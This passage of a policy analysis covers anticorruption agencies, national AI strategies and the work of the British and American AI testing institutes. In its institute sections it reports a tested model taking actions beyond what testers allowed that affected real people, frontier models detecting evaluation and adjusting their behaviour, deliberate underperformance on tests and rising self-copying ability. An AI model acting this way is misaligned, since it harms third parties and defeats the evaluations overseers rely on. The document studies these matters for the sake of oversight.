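Romanian politicians used similar methods. A 2007 law decriminalised some kinds of bank fraud, which ended ongoing investigations, and parliament repeatedly refused to let the DNA investigate its members. In July 2018, the government got the DNA's best-known chief, Laura Codruța Kövesi, dismissed. She became the EU's first chief prosecutor the following year. In Malawi, where the Anti-Corruption Bureau can both investigate and prosecute, high-level prosecutions in a case involving the businessman Zuneth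 Sattar also led to a backlash, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Political Economy in the weeds* (2026).

Retaliation by politicians suggests that an agency is more than a façade, because they have little reason to attack one that threatens nobody. It doesn't prove that the agency does good work, since agencies can also be used against political rivals, as Romanian legislators said of the country's National Anticorruption Directorate (DNA). Even a weak agency can provoke retaliation. Italy's anticorruption office could do little more than study corruption, but the government disbanded it after it published a damning report in 2007.

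### Reputation as a defence

If politicians can undo any legal safeguard, an agency needs people who will punish them politically for doing so. Tomic (2025) argues in *Breaking Through Political Barriers* that the usual advice to governments, to give an agency formal independence and strong powers, has reached its limits. Politicians who cannot legally dismiss an agency's director can still intimidate staff, influence appointments informally or have other offices withhold their help. Tomic therefore wants international organisations to train agency leaders in "reputational activism", which means building a public following and a coalition of allies, and knowing when to call on them.

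Tomic warns that many agency leaders become "barking dogs" who attack politicians so harshly that they damage their own standing. Restraint helps agencies that investigate and punish more than it helps those that only work on prevention. In some societies, people resent any open criticism of those in power.

Tomic also proposes league tables to compare how well agencies handle their cases and how well governments treat their agencies. These tables would have to record the rank of the accused and what happened in court, as Tomic suggests, because a table that only counted cases would have shown Romania's NAPO improving every year while it left ministers alone. Another proposal is to look for governments that expect to lose the next election, since they may be willing to strengthen an agency that will soon be watching their opponents.

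Tomic does not test these proposals, and the existing cases only partly support them. Latvia and Indonesia show that public support can save an agency. When Latvia's parliament interfered with the KNAB's investigations, citizens and independent media defended the agency, the president moved to dissolve parliament, and new elections brought reformers to power. But Kuris notes that the agencies that survived confrontation also had fairly independent media, impartial courts and reformist politicians on their side, so reputation might not have helped without them. He also studied only agencies that had lasted at least ten years, which leaves out any that built a good reputation but were closed sooner. Indonesia's KPK was still widely admired when parliament changed the law governing it in 2019.

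## National AI strategies and AI committees

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out what it hopes to gain from artificial intelligence and how it plans to achieve it. Many strategies also announce a council, an ethics committee or an office to carry them out. Canada published the first national strategy in 2017. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) reports a search of 205 countries, which found that 95 had a strategy by the end of 2025 and another 30 were writing one.

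A national AI strategy threatens nobody in power, unlike an anticorruption agency, and a ministry can produce one with a small team and some donor money. If decoupling of paper commitments from practice is common anywhere in AI policy, it should be common among national strategies.

### Who encourages governments to write them

Four international organisations do much of the promotion, and none of them can force a government to act.

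The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019. In them, it calls for AI that is safe, fair, transparent and accountable, and advises governments to invest in research and skills. The OECD also keeps a public database of AI policies, so it is easy to see which governments have none. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a 2026 case study, describes a toolkit the organisation is preparing to help governments write policies in line with the principles.

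UNESCO's 193 member states approved the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, and governments implement it voluntarily. To help them, UNESCO developed the AI Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure. UNESCO says it has been working on these assessments with more than fifty countries.

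The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which gives its members a common set of priorities. The SME Finance Forum's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* introduces a World Bank handbook for policymakers on drawing up a national approach to AI. Other bodies help countries draft their strategies directly. The United Nations University says that a network it runs contributed to Cambodia's strategy for 2025–2030.

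Most developing countries had little part in writing the international texts. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven non-UN AI agreements and initiatives it examined, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The UNESCO recommendation is the main exception, since developing countries participated broadly in drafting it.

### From assessment to strategy

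Kenya went from an international assessment to a national document in nine months. The education minister launched the country's UNESCO readiness report in June 2024 at a Nairobi forum attended by 13 ministers and over 700 other participants, according to *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Kenya's delegation to UNESCO. allAfrica reported that one recommendation at the forum was for Kenya to build more technology hubs. The participants also adopted a statement endorsing the African Union's strategy and welcoming UNESCO's assessments, according to the GCED Clearinghouse.

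The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) followed in March 2025. It contains a table of the UNESCO results, as well as plans for AI research and innovation hubs. In the acknowledgements, a senior official thanks Germany's development ministry, the European Union, a Canadian research funder and the British foreign office for their support.

Elsewhere, the assessors recommended new bodies. UNESCO's report on Namibia called for a national institute for responsible AI when the country's data protection law was still a draft (van der Walt, *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*). In Chile, UNESCO made recommendations for updating the national AI policy and developing institutions to govern AI. UNDP published its *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* in November 2025. Bangladesh's draft AI policy for 2026–2030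 would create an independent oversight committee, a project office and an innovation fund, and make a data authority the central AI regulator. None of this was in operation when the World Bank described it in 2026.

The order of events does not prove that the assessments led to the institutions. Egypt founded its AI council in 2019 and had published two strategies before its EU-funded UNESCO assessment appeared in September 2025 (Benamara, 2025, *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report*). Kazakhstan began its assessment only after passing an AI law in 2025 (Digital Watch, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*). Even in Kenya, the country's own ambassador to UNESCO presented the recommendation about technology hubs, so Kenyan officials may have used the UNESCO process to win support for plans they already favoured.

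### How alike the strategies are

World society theorists would expect governments with very different economies to write similar strategies. Faveri and Bhasin tested for similarity by reading 74 national strategies in English, including updated versions, and three regional ones. They listed the goals, methods and principles that appeared in these documents and marked each one as present or absent in every strategy.

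| Item | National strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Nearly every government endorsed ethical AI, but most did not make law a main way of achieving it. Fewer than 30 strategies focused on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without the commitments needed to put it into practice. Many governments also aim to lead in AI, as Kenya does in planning to be Africa's leading AI hub, but most of them will not achieve this, whatever they do.

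The counts are good evidence that the strategies are alike, but weaker evidence that they are becoming more alike. Faveri and Bhasin define convergence as policies moving from different positions towards a common one, but the two most common goals appeared in strategies from the first years. Faveri and Bhasin also plotted how many strategies contained each item in each year, without adjusting for the number published that year. Their sample has 18 strategies from 2019 and nine from 2020, so even an item found in every strategy would appear to halve in popularity. They acknowledge this, and point out that percentages would be unreliable too because some years have only three or five strategies.

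National AI strategies in Africa matched their regional strategy more closely than those in the European Union or the Nordic and Baltic countries matched theirs. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with little expertise used the African Union's strategy as a template. But Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia all had strategies before the African Union did, so the African Union's drafters may have copied from them, or all of them may have copied from the OECD and UNESCO. A regional strategy with a long list of aims will also match almost any national strategy.

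*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) examined fewer strategies in more depth and found more variety. It compared strategies from January 2018 to June 2025 in 25 countries from different regions and income groups, under eight headings that included regulation, public investment, ethics and workforce training. Governments wrote about the same problems but chose different solutions. Some planned extensive subsidies, tax credits or purchasing rules to increase demand for AI, while others barely mentioned them. A few wanted to lead in setting technical standards, but most deferred to international ones. Radu also wrote a working paper on national strategies for the World Bank (Blavatnik School of Government, *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies*, 2026).

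The two studies are compatible because they measured similarity at different levels of detail. In Faveri and Bhasin's table, a government that plans to spend billions on research and one that plans a single university centre would both count as supporting research, while Radu could tell them apart. Neither study shows that governments copied each other, since governments facing the same technology may reach the same conclusions independently. A better test would compare the wording of strategies with the OECD and UNESCO texts, and check whether countries with the same donors have more similar strategies than countries with similar economies.

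### Kenya's missing budget line

Kenya estimated the cost of its AI strategy, and so did more than most African governments to prepare to carry it out. Kimumwe, of the digital rights organisation CIPESA, found that most African countries that had or were preparing an AI policy or strategy had not estimated the cost. Rwanda funds its policy project by project, while Egypt and Mauritius rely on the budgets of existing programmes.

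The estimated cost of Kenya's strategy was 152 billion shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year. Yet Kimumwe found no dedicated money for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget. The whole allocation for information and communications technology was 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Even all of that would have covered less than a third of the strategy's average annual cost.

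The gap is probably slightly narrower than it appears from these figures, because the strategy includes digital infrastructure and skills, which some of the 8.6 billion will fund. Kenya also hoped to attract private investment. But without its own budget line, an AI programme has to compete for money with every other digital project, and parliament cannot easily check what the government has spent on it.

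The strategy also promised a national AI policy as an early milestone. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, eighteen months after the strategy's date, an official said the government was still validating a draft. The ministry's two most senior officials had to approve it before the public could comment. Eighteen months is not unusually long for a government to write a policy, but writing one takes much less money than building a network of research hubs, so a lack of funds alone does not explain the delay well.

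Some Kenyan officials have changed how they work. The Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund, quotes an agricultural officer in Kisii County who took an online AI course run by UNESCO and Oxford University. He now uses digital tools to register farmers for subsidies and identify crop pests. The fund was presenting its own success stories, and UNESCO could have offered the course even if Kenya had no AI strategy. Still, the officer's daily work changed, which a new committee in the capital might not have achieved.

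The Kenyan government has adopted an AI strategy but has not yet given it its own budget. A working group and a steering committee helped write it. The test of any successor body will be whether it can make a ministry change a project or refuse to buy a system.

### Officials describe the obstacles

Kenya's difficulties are common in the region. In March 2026, officials from 12 African countries met in Nairobi at a workshop that the OECD organised with the French development agency and the British foreign office. They described shortages of computing power, reliable data and skilled staff, many of whom leave for jobs abroad. Money often ran out after a project's pilot stage. According to the OECD's case study, most countries were still developing clear mandates for their institutions, coordination between ministries, and ways of monitoring progress.

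The officials' account suggests that governments are sincere but lack the means. But the officials were speaking at a meeting with donors, where they had good reason to talk about money rather than reluctance. Kimumwe attributes the missing funds to a lack of political will. He points to the African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection, which governments adopted in 2014 and which took nine years to enter into force.

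His own figures on data protection complicate this argument. Forty African countries have passed data protection laws, but only 16 have ratified the convention. Many governments therefore took the harder step of passing a law without the easier one of ratifying, which is the opposite of making a promise and not acting on it. However, Kimumwe says that many of the authorities responsible for enforcing these laws lack secure funding and answer to political appointees instead of parliament.

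Regulators elsewhere also complain about money. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries, as one would expect if governments are unable to act. But poverty can explain only part of the gap between law and enforcement. In a separate assessment of 53 economies, the World Bank found that countries at every income level fell short of the minimum needed to enforce their data protection rules, even where the law was good.

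### Councils and agencies

Governments have been slower to create AI agencies than to write strategies. The World Bank found a dedicated AI agency in about a tenth of the 20 low-income countries it examined, compared with 39% of 69 high-income countries. Poor countries would probably have more agencies if they were creating them mainly to please donors. They seem to have copied strategies more often than agencies, perhaps because an agency has to pay salaries every year.

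Many governments give the work to existing bodies instead. Rwanda's policy assigns implementation to a Responsible AI Office in the technology ministry, ethical guidelines to the utilities regulator, and data protection to the cyber security authority. Ethiopia has an AI institute to coordinate the work, but the technology ministry oversees policy, and the communications regulator, the health ministry and the central bank each keep responsibility for their own field. Kimumwe predicts that such arrangements will lead to rivalry and conflicting priorities. There is some evidence of progress in Rwanda, where the OECD lists national AI ethics guidelines among the country's initiatives. However, guidelines are one of the cheaper tasks in the policy, and showing that anyone follows them would take evidence from ministries' purchases or projects.

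Egypt chose a stronger central body, the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the cabinet approved and the technology minister chairs. The council includes ministries and outside experts. Its executive arm, the Egyptian Center for Responsible AI, writes standards and advises ministries. Egypt has also developed an Arabic language model called Karnak, which public offices use to process documents.

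But Egypt's Personal Data Protection Center, which is supposed to check that AI systems handle personal data lawfully, began operating only in late 2025, six years after the council was founded. The World Bank presents this as a practical sequence, in which political authority creates coordination quickly and technical capacity follows. For those six years, Egypt had a body to promote and plan AI but no working data protection regulator to restrain its use. Egypt's experience so far shows that a council can help a government use AI, but it is harder to show that a council can stop a harmful use.

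The organisations that promote AI institutions know about these risks. The World Bank warns against isomorphic mimicry, and uses the term "AI-washing" for institutions that governments set up to "do AI" without changing anything in practice. The OECD concludes that enforcing existing laws may work better than creating new institutions where regulators have little capacity. This advice is more cautious than the advice anticorruption agencies received in the 1990s, but whether it changes anything will depend on what donors fund.

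### What changed after a first strategy

Part of *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, 2026) followed many countries from 2019 to 2023 to examine what happened around the adoption of a first national AI strategy. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that adopted a strategy with the change in other countries over the same period. For example, if a score for online public services rose by five points in countries with a new strategy and by four points in the others, the estimated effect would be one point. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as adopters having been richer all along.

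The effects they found were small and statistically uncertain, and they chose not to interpret any of them as causal. These results are evidence against the idea that a strategy soon brings a large improvement in digital government. They are much weaker evidence on whether strategies affect the governance of AI, because the outcomes were general measures such as broadband access and the UN's E-Government Development Index, which covers online services, telecommunications and education. A government could use its strategy to ban a dangerous use of facial recognition without affecting either measure, and both could improve for unrelated reasons, such as a new undersea cable.

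The data also covered only five years. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the researchers had to carry some scores forward, and a country that adopted a strategy in 2022 had hardly any time to show results. The dates of adoption are also uncertain. Kimumwe dates Rwanda's policy to 2019, but the OECD dates it to 2022. For Ghana's strategy, Kimumwe gives 2022 and the OECD gives 2023. A three-year error could misclassify most of a country's data as coming before or after adoption.

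Measuring AI readiness directly would create a different problem, because the Government AI Readiness Index, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used for their main comparison of countries, gives credit for having a national AI strategy. A government could raise its score by publishing a strategy, and a researcher who used the score as an outcome would mistake the increase for evidence that the strategy had worked.

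Wealth does not fully determine how well prepared a country is for AI, so policy may also matter. World Bank researchers compared countries' scores on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index with what their economic structure would predict, and found that several did better than expected. But good schools or early investment in broadband could explain this as easily as an AI strategy.

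### Strategies as a step towards law

Defenders of AI strategies argue that having a strategy makes later action easier. AI affects health, finance, education and policing, so ministries need a common plan. Donors and investors want to see a document before they commit money. Officials who have spent a year consulting on a strategy will be better prepared to write a law. If this is right, the lack of results in the first few years is unsurprising.

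The evidence on coordination is mostly about how institutions are designed. The World Bank considers fragmented bureaucracy the main obstacle to good AI policy, and recommends that a central body set direction while ministries do the work. It says councils of ministers tend to decide slowly, cannot carry out policy themselves, and depend on political support and a competent secretariat. Kenya's strategy had support from donors but no budget line from the country's own treasury.

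The argument about law has more support. Vietnam published a national AI strategy in 2021 and passed an AI law in 2025. South Korea published its strategy in 2019, and its AI law also dates from 2025.

However, both laws also borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier AI systems. The European example, more than the earlier strategies, may explain why these governments legislated when they did. Few governments have so far moved from a strategy to a law. By the World Bank's count, only six economies outside the EU had passed a law covering AI in every sector by August 2026, although dozens had strategies. One of the six, Japan, chose a law without penalties. The laws are so new that there is little information about whether anyone enforces them.

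Regulators have meanwhile acted against AI companies under older laws. In 2023, two years before Kenya had an AI strategy, its data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. The same year, Senegal's data protection commission refused to let a company use facial recognition to monitor its employees.

In January 2026, the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by the frontier developer xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government used a 2012 cybercrime law, so it needed neither a national AI strategy nor an AI committee to act. It lifted the ban five days later, after xAI had added safeguards. This is a rare case of a developing country acting against a frontier developer and the developer then changing its product. Other governments in Southeast Asia also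 restricted Grok that month, so the change cannot be attributed to the Philippines alone.

Kimumwe wants African countries to pass laws specifically about AI, while the OECD and the World Bank advise them to start with the laws they have. The cases above support starting with existing laws for harms those laws already cover, such as the misuse of personal data. They do not show that a cybercrime law would help with other problems, such as a model whose developer has not tested it for dangerous abilities. To address that, a government would need a new power to demand information or testing.

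A law doesn't guarantee compliance either, even in a rich country. Italy's data protection regulator fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, but the company has neither paid nor deleted the data. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer and privacy laws, and Meta responded that it might leave the country. A government's power over a foreign AI company depends partly on how much the company wants to stay in its market, and a national strategy does little to change that.

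## The British and American AI institutes and the developers they test

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, and other governments soon copied them. According to IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an early think tank survey, both were technical bodies inside government that concentrated on testing advanced models and had no regulatory powers. They have had more time to work with frontier developers than later institutes, so if such bodies can change developers' practices without the power to compel them, the effect should appear first among the developers these two test.

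### Two institutes without a law of their own

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliament passed no law to create it, so ministers can rename or close it without a vote. But it is well equipped. The AI Security Institute lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) allocated AISI £240 million from a four-year research budget, or about £60 million a year. By then AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

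The American institute is part of a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It had no law of its own either in June 2026, when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to give it one and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

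| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Head in late 2026 | Henry de Zoete | An acting director, who also runs the parent agency |
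| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The United States is home to most frontier developers and could easily afford to give its centre more than $10 million. The centre can borrow specialists from other federal agencies, but it would need a great many to match AISI.

### How pre-deployment testing works

Before a test, the developer and the institute sign a memorandum of understanding, which sets out in general terms what the developer will share and how the institute will protect it. The American institute signed its first memorandums, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. By May 2026 it had updated both and reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

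The developer then gives the testers access to a model it has not yet released, normally over a secure connection so that the model stays on the developer's computers. The testers may get a version that ordinary customers never see. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 using a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Testers need such versions to learn what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

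To measure a model's ability, testers give it a task, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated computer network, and record how often it succeeds. To measure its safeguards, experts try to get it to help with something its developer meant it to refuse, and record how much effort that takes.

Because a model does not behave the same way every time, testers have to repeat each task. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With time for only five runs, AISI would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even in 43 runs, behaviour that occurs 1% of the time has about a 65% chance of not appearing. A developer that gives testers days instead of weeks therefore limits what they can find, even if it shares everything else they ask for.

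The institute reports its findings privately, so the developer can fix a weakness before outsiders learn of it. The developer decides how to respond. It can strengthen its safeguards, watch more closely for misuse, limit who gets the model, or release it unchanged. It may then describe the tests in the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks that developers publish alongside the model.

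The institute may also publish something, but often much less than it told the developer. Two years passed before the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of trends across its tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report presented the results as overall trends, which makes it hard to work out how a particular company responded.

### What developers changed after testing

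British officials have often said that AISI's testing leads to fixes. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, said in *Our 2025 year in review* that work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. The minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK government said in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), that AISI was already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

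*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and cites DSIT's 2025–26 annual report. All four statements therefore trace back to AISI or the department that funds it, so they amount to one piece of evidence. In the annual report, the department's most senior official sums up AISI's year by counting models tested, access agreements and technical staff. Those figures show that the government equipped AISI and that AISI did its work, but not whether companies acted on the results. Aid donors had a similar problem when they counted trained investigators in anticorruption agencies.

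Developers have confirmed some of the fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI said the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse, and some of those reports led to changes. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a general way around them.

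The companies' accounts are better evidence than the British government's, because companies are reluctant to admit flaws and they described specific repairs. But they chose which repairs to describe, and being seen to cooperate with governments helps their reputation. Several system cards also mention tests by one or both institutes, but this shows only that the tests took place.

More importantly, the developers had every reason to fix these flaws. OpenAI did not want strangers taking over its customers' sessions, and fixing the problem took a day's work. The institutes supplied valuable skill and an outside view, but they did not have to persuade anyone to give up revenue. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* makes a more ambitious claim, that AISI's work helps companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions". A company that delayed a profitable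 model because of an institute's findings would be much stronger evidence of influence, but neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic account describes such a case.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has some evidence of results from its own tests. It compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other. This comparison is more informative than a count of flaws, which can rise simply because testers have more access, and it shows that much stronger safeguards were possible. But AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and the strength of safeguards varied between models.

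The measurement also cannot show that testing caused the difference. Suppose the time needed to break a developer's safeguards has risen from one hour to ten at a developer that works with AISI, and from one hour to eight at one that refuses. Most of the improvement would then have happened without AISI. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without results for each developer, which AISI could publish some months after release, when the developers have had time to fix the flaws.

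The Mythos 5 test is easier to examine because AISI and Anthropic both published accounts of it. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this publicly on 4 August 2026. On 23 October, Anthropic published an investigation of the model's behaviour, and AISI published a separate report.

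So a finding by AISI led a developer to examine its model in public, which is a smaller change in behaviour than retraining or withholding the model. AISI also changed its own practice and no longer enables internet access by default. That protects outsiders from the tests, but it may make the next problem of this kind harder to find, because testers can't observe what a model would do with internet access if it has none.

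### Releases that the White House restricted

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Anthropic had already withdrawn its Mythos and Fable models after the administration imposed an export control order on the company. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

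These restrictions cost the developers far more than repairing a flaw would have, since they lost customers they would otherwise have served. But the requests came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, not from the American testing centre. The centre may still have had some influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that in about April the commerce secretary had invited the heads of those two offices to help manage the centre, so they could have seen its results before they approached OpenAI. Without published tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's findings persuaded them or they would have acted anyway.

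The administration described its approach as voluntary. In an executive order earlier in June, it had promised a process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and said this would not become a licensing system. But OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI had just seen a competitor withdraw its best models under an export control order, so the threat of legal force may explain its cooperation better than respect for the testers does.

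### How Britain lost its early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI's influence is fragile because no law requires developers to share their models. Events in the autumn of 2026 illustrated this fragility.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, published on 9 September, that it was the first Anthropic model released without AISI taking part in pre-release evaluations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered the models launched that week.

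A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The reason given for applying this to OpenAI and Anthropic was that "they're American companies". On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

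Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's models, with at least 32 days between the first reports about Mythos 5.1 and the reversal. AISI may have missed four models from the two companies, which is a lot for an institute that had tested just over 30 in its first two and a half years.

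The example also differs a little from their argument, which is mainly about developers' goodwill. The British lost access because another government asked the companies to withhold it. Neither company is known to have wanted to keep AISI out, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. DSIT does not seem to have foreseen the loss, since none of the ten principal risks on its register in March 2026 was specifically about losing access to AI models. The closest was a general risk about geopolitical conditions, which DSIT rated "unlikely".

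A British law could have required testing before a company sold a model in Britain, which would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial reason to press the White House for permission. If the White House had still refused, the companies would have had to choose between obeying their own government and selling in a smaller market. They could have launched later in Britain, so British customers would have had to wait for the models even though AISI had its legal powers. The law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

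AISI could still test models that were on sale to the public, much as any customer could. But it lost the chance to report problems before a model's release, and perhaps access to versions without safeguards. The reversal lets developers share their models with AISI again, but they still do not have to.

### Does trust achieve more than compulsion?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that trust gets an institute cooperation that a law can't. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it can hardly make the company's engineers explain how the safeguards work or suggest where to look for weaknesses. A company under compulsion may send its lawyers and do the minimum. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its collaborations give it privileged access to how developers work and let it support their decisions on safety. OpenAI's 2025 account fits this, since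 the company let AISI examine non-public details of its safeguards.

Expertise also gives AISI influence that doesn't depend on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its most critical asset its technical staff, who joined despite lower salaries than private companies pay. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on this by helping to set up a British industry of testing firms and by researching ways to verify what AI systems do, but they warn against overstretching the staff. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit for some of this work, but an institute that offered more than pre-deployment testing would lose less if its access ended again.

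An institute that relies on developers' trust has to preserve it, so testers who want early access to the next model have a reason to keep quiet about the current one. IAPS noted early on that critics worried the first institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. AISI's public report on Mythos 5 is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, since it embarrassed both AISI and a developer it depended on. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model about a month later, but the White House request, which also went to OpenAI, is a more likely explanation than retaliation.

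Legal powers and cooperation can also exist together. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares several ways of governing AI, including on whether they hold anyone to account. By the definition he uses, an overseer must be able to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices as strong on all three, since the agency reviews devices before sale and can withdraw their authorisation. AISI can do only the first, and only for as long as developers and the White House allow it. Rost acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgement, but nobody disputes that the FDA has these legal powers.

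The comparison with medical devices is also limited because most of the AI devices the agency has approved are narrow systems, which its reviewers can still assess. Rost points out that recent frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so an institute with full legal access could still get the wrong answer. More power would not fix this form of means-ends decoupling, though better methods and more candid engineers might.

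Trust seems to work well for flaws that a developer wants to fix, but much less is known about flaws that would be expensive to fix. A power to demand access would be most useful for these expensive flaws, as a last resort. The evidence for this is thin, because the one government that has restricted releases acted through the White House and published little about its reasons. AISI could provide a clearer test by stating, some time after each release, whether it had advised the developer to delay or restrict the model and whether the developer had done so.

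### From "safety" to "security"

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change led some people to fear that the government had lost interest in the risk that AI systems might escape human control.

A comparison of AISI's work before and after the renaming gives them little support. AISI already concentrated on the misuse of models before the change, so the new name suited much of its work. It has also continued to study the loss of control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the change, covers whether models can copy themselves to other computers and whether they deliberately underperform in tests. Success rates on the self-copying tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according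 to the AI Security Institute. Its list of research areas still includes alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably behave as intended, and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

The AI Security Institute's other work since its renaming is similarly mixed. It found that the leading open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It also studied how chatbots persuade people, which concerns politics as much as security. In June 2026, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement that the institute describes as being on "advanced AI safety and security", so the word "safety" is still in use.

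Lists of publications are an imperfect guide because they do not show how many people work on each subject or which projects never started. Still, the new name seems to have changed AISI's work much less than its public image. This is a mild case of decoupling, and it may have been useful, because a new government got a name that suited its priorities and the researchers mostly continued their existing work.

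In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the American institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with regulation. The centre was to be the industry's main contact in government, test for national security risks and assess foreign models. It continued testing after the change. It kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer and later signed up three more companies.

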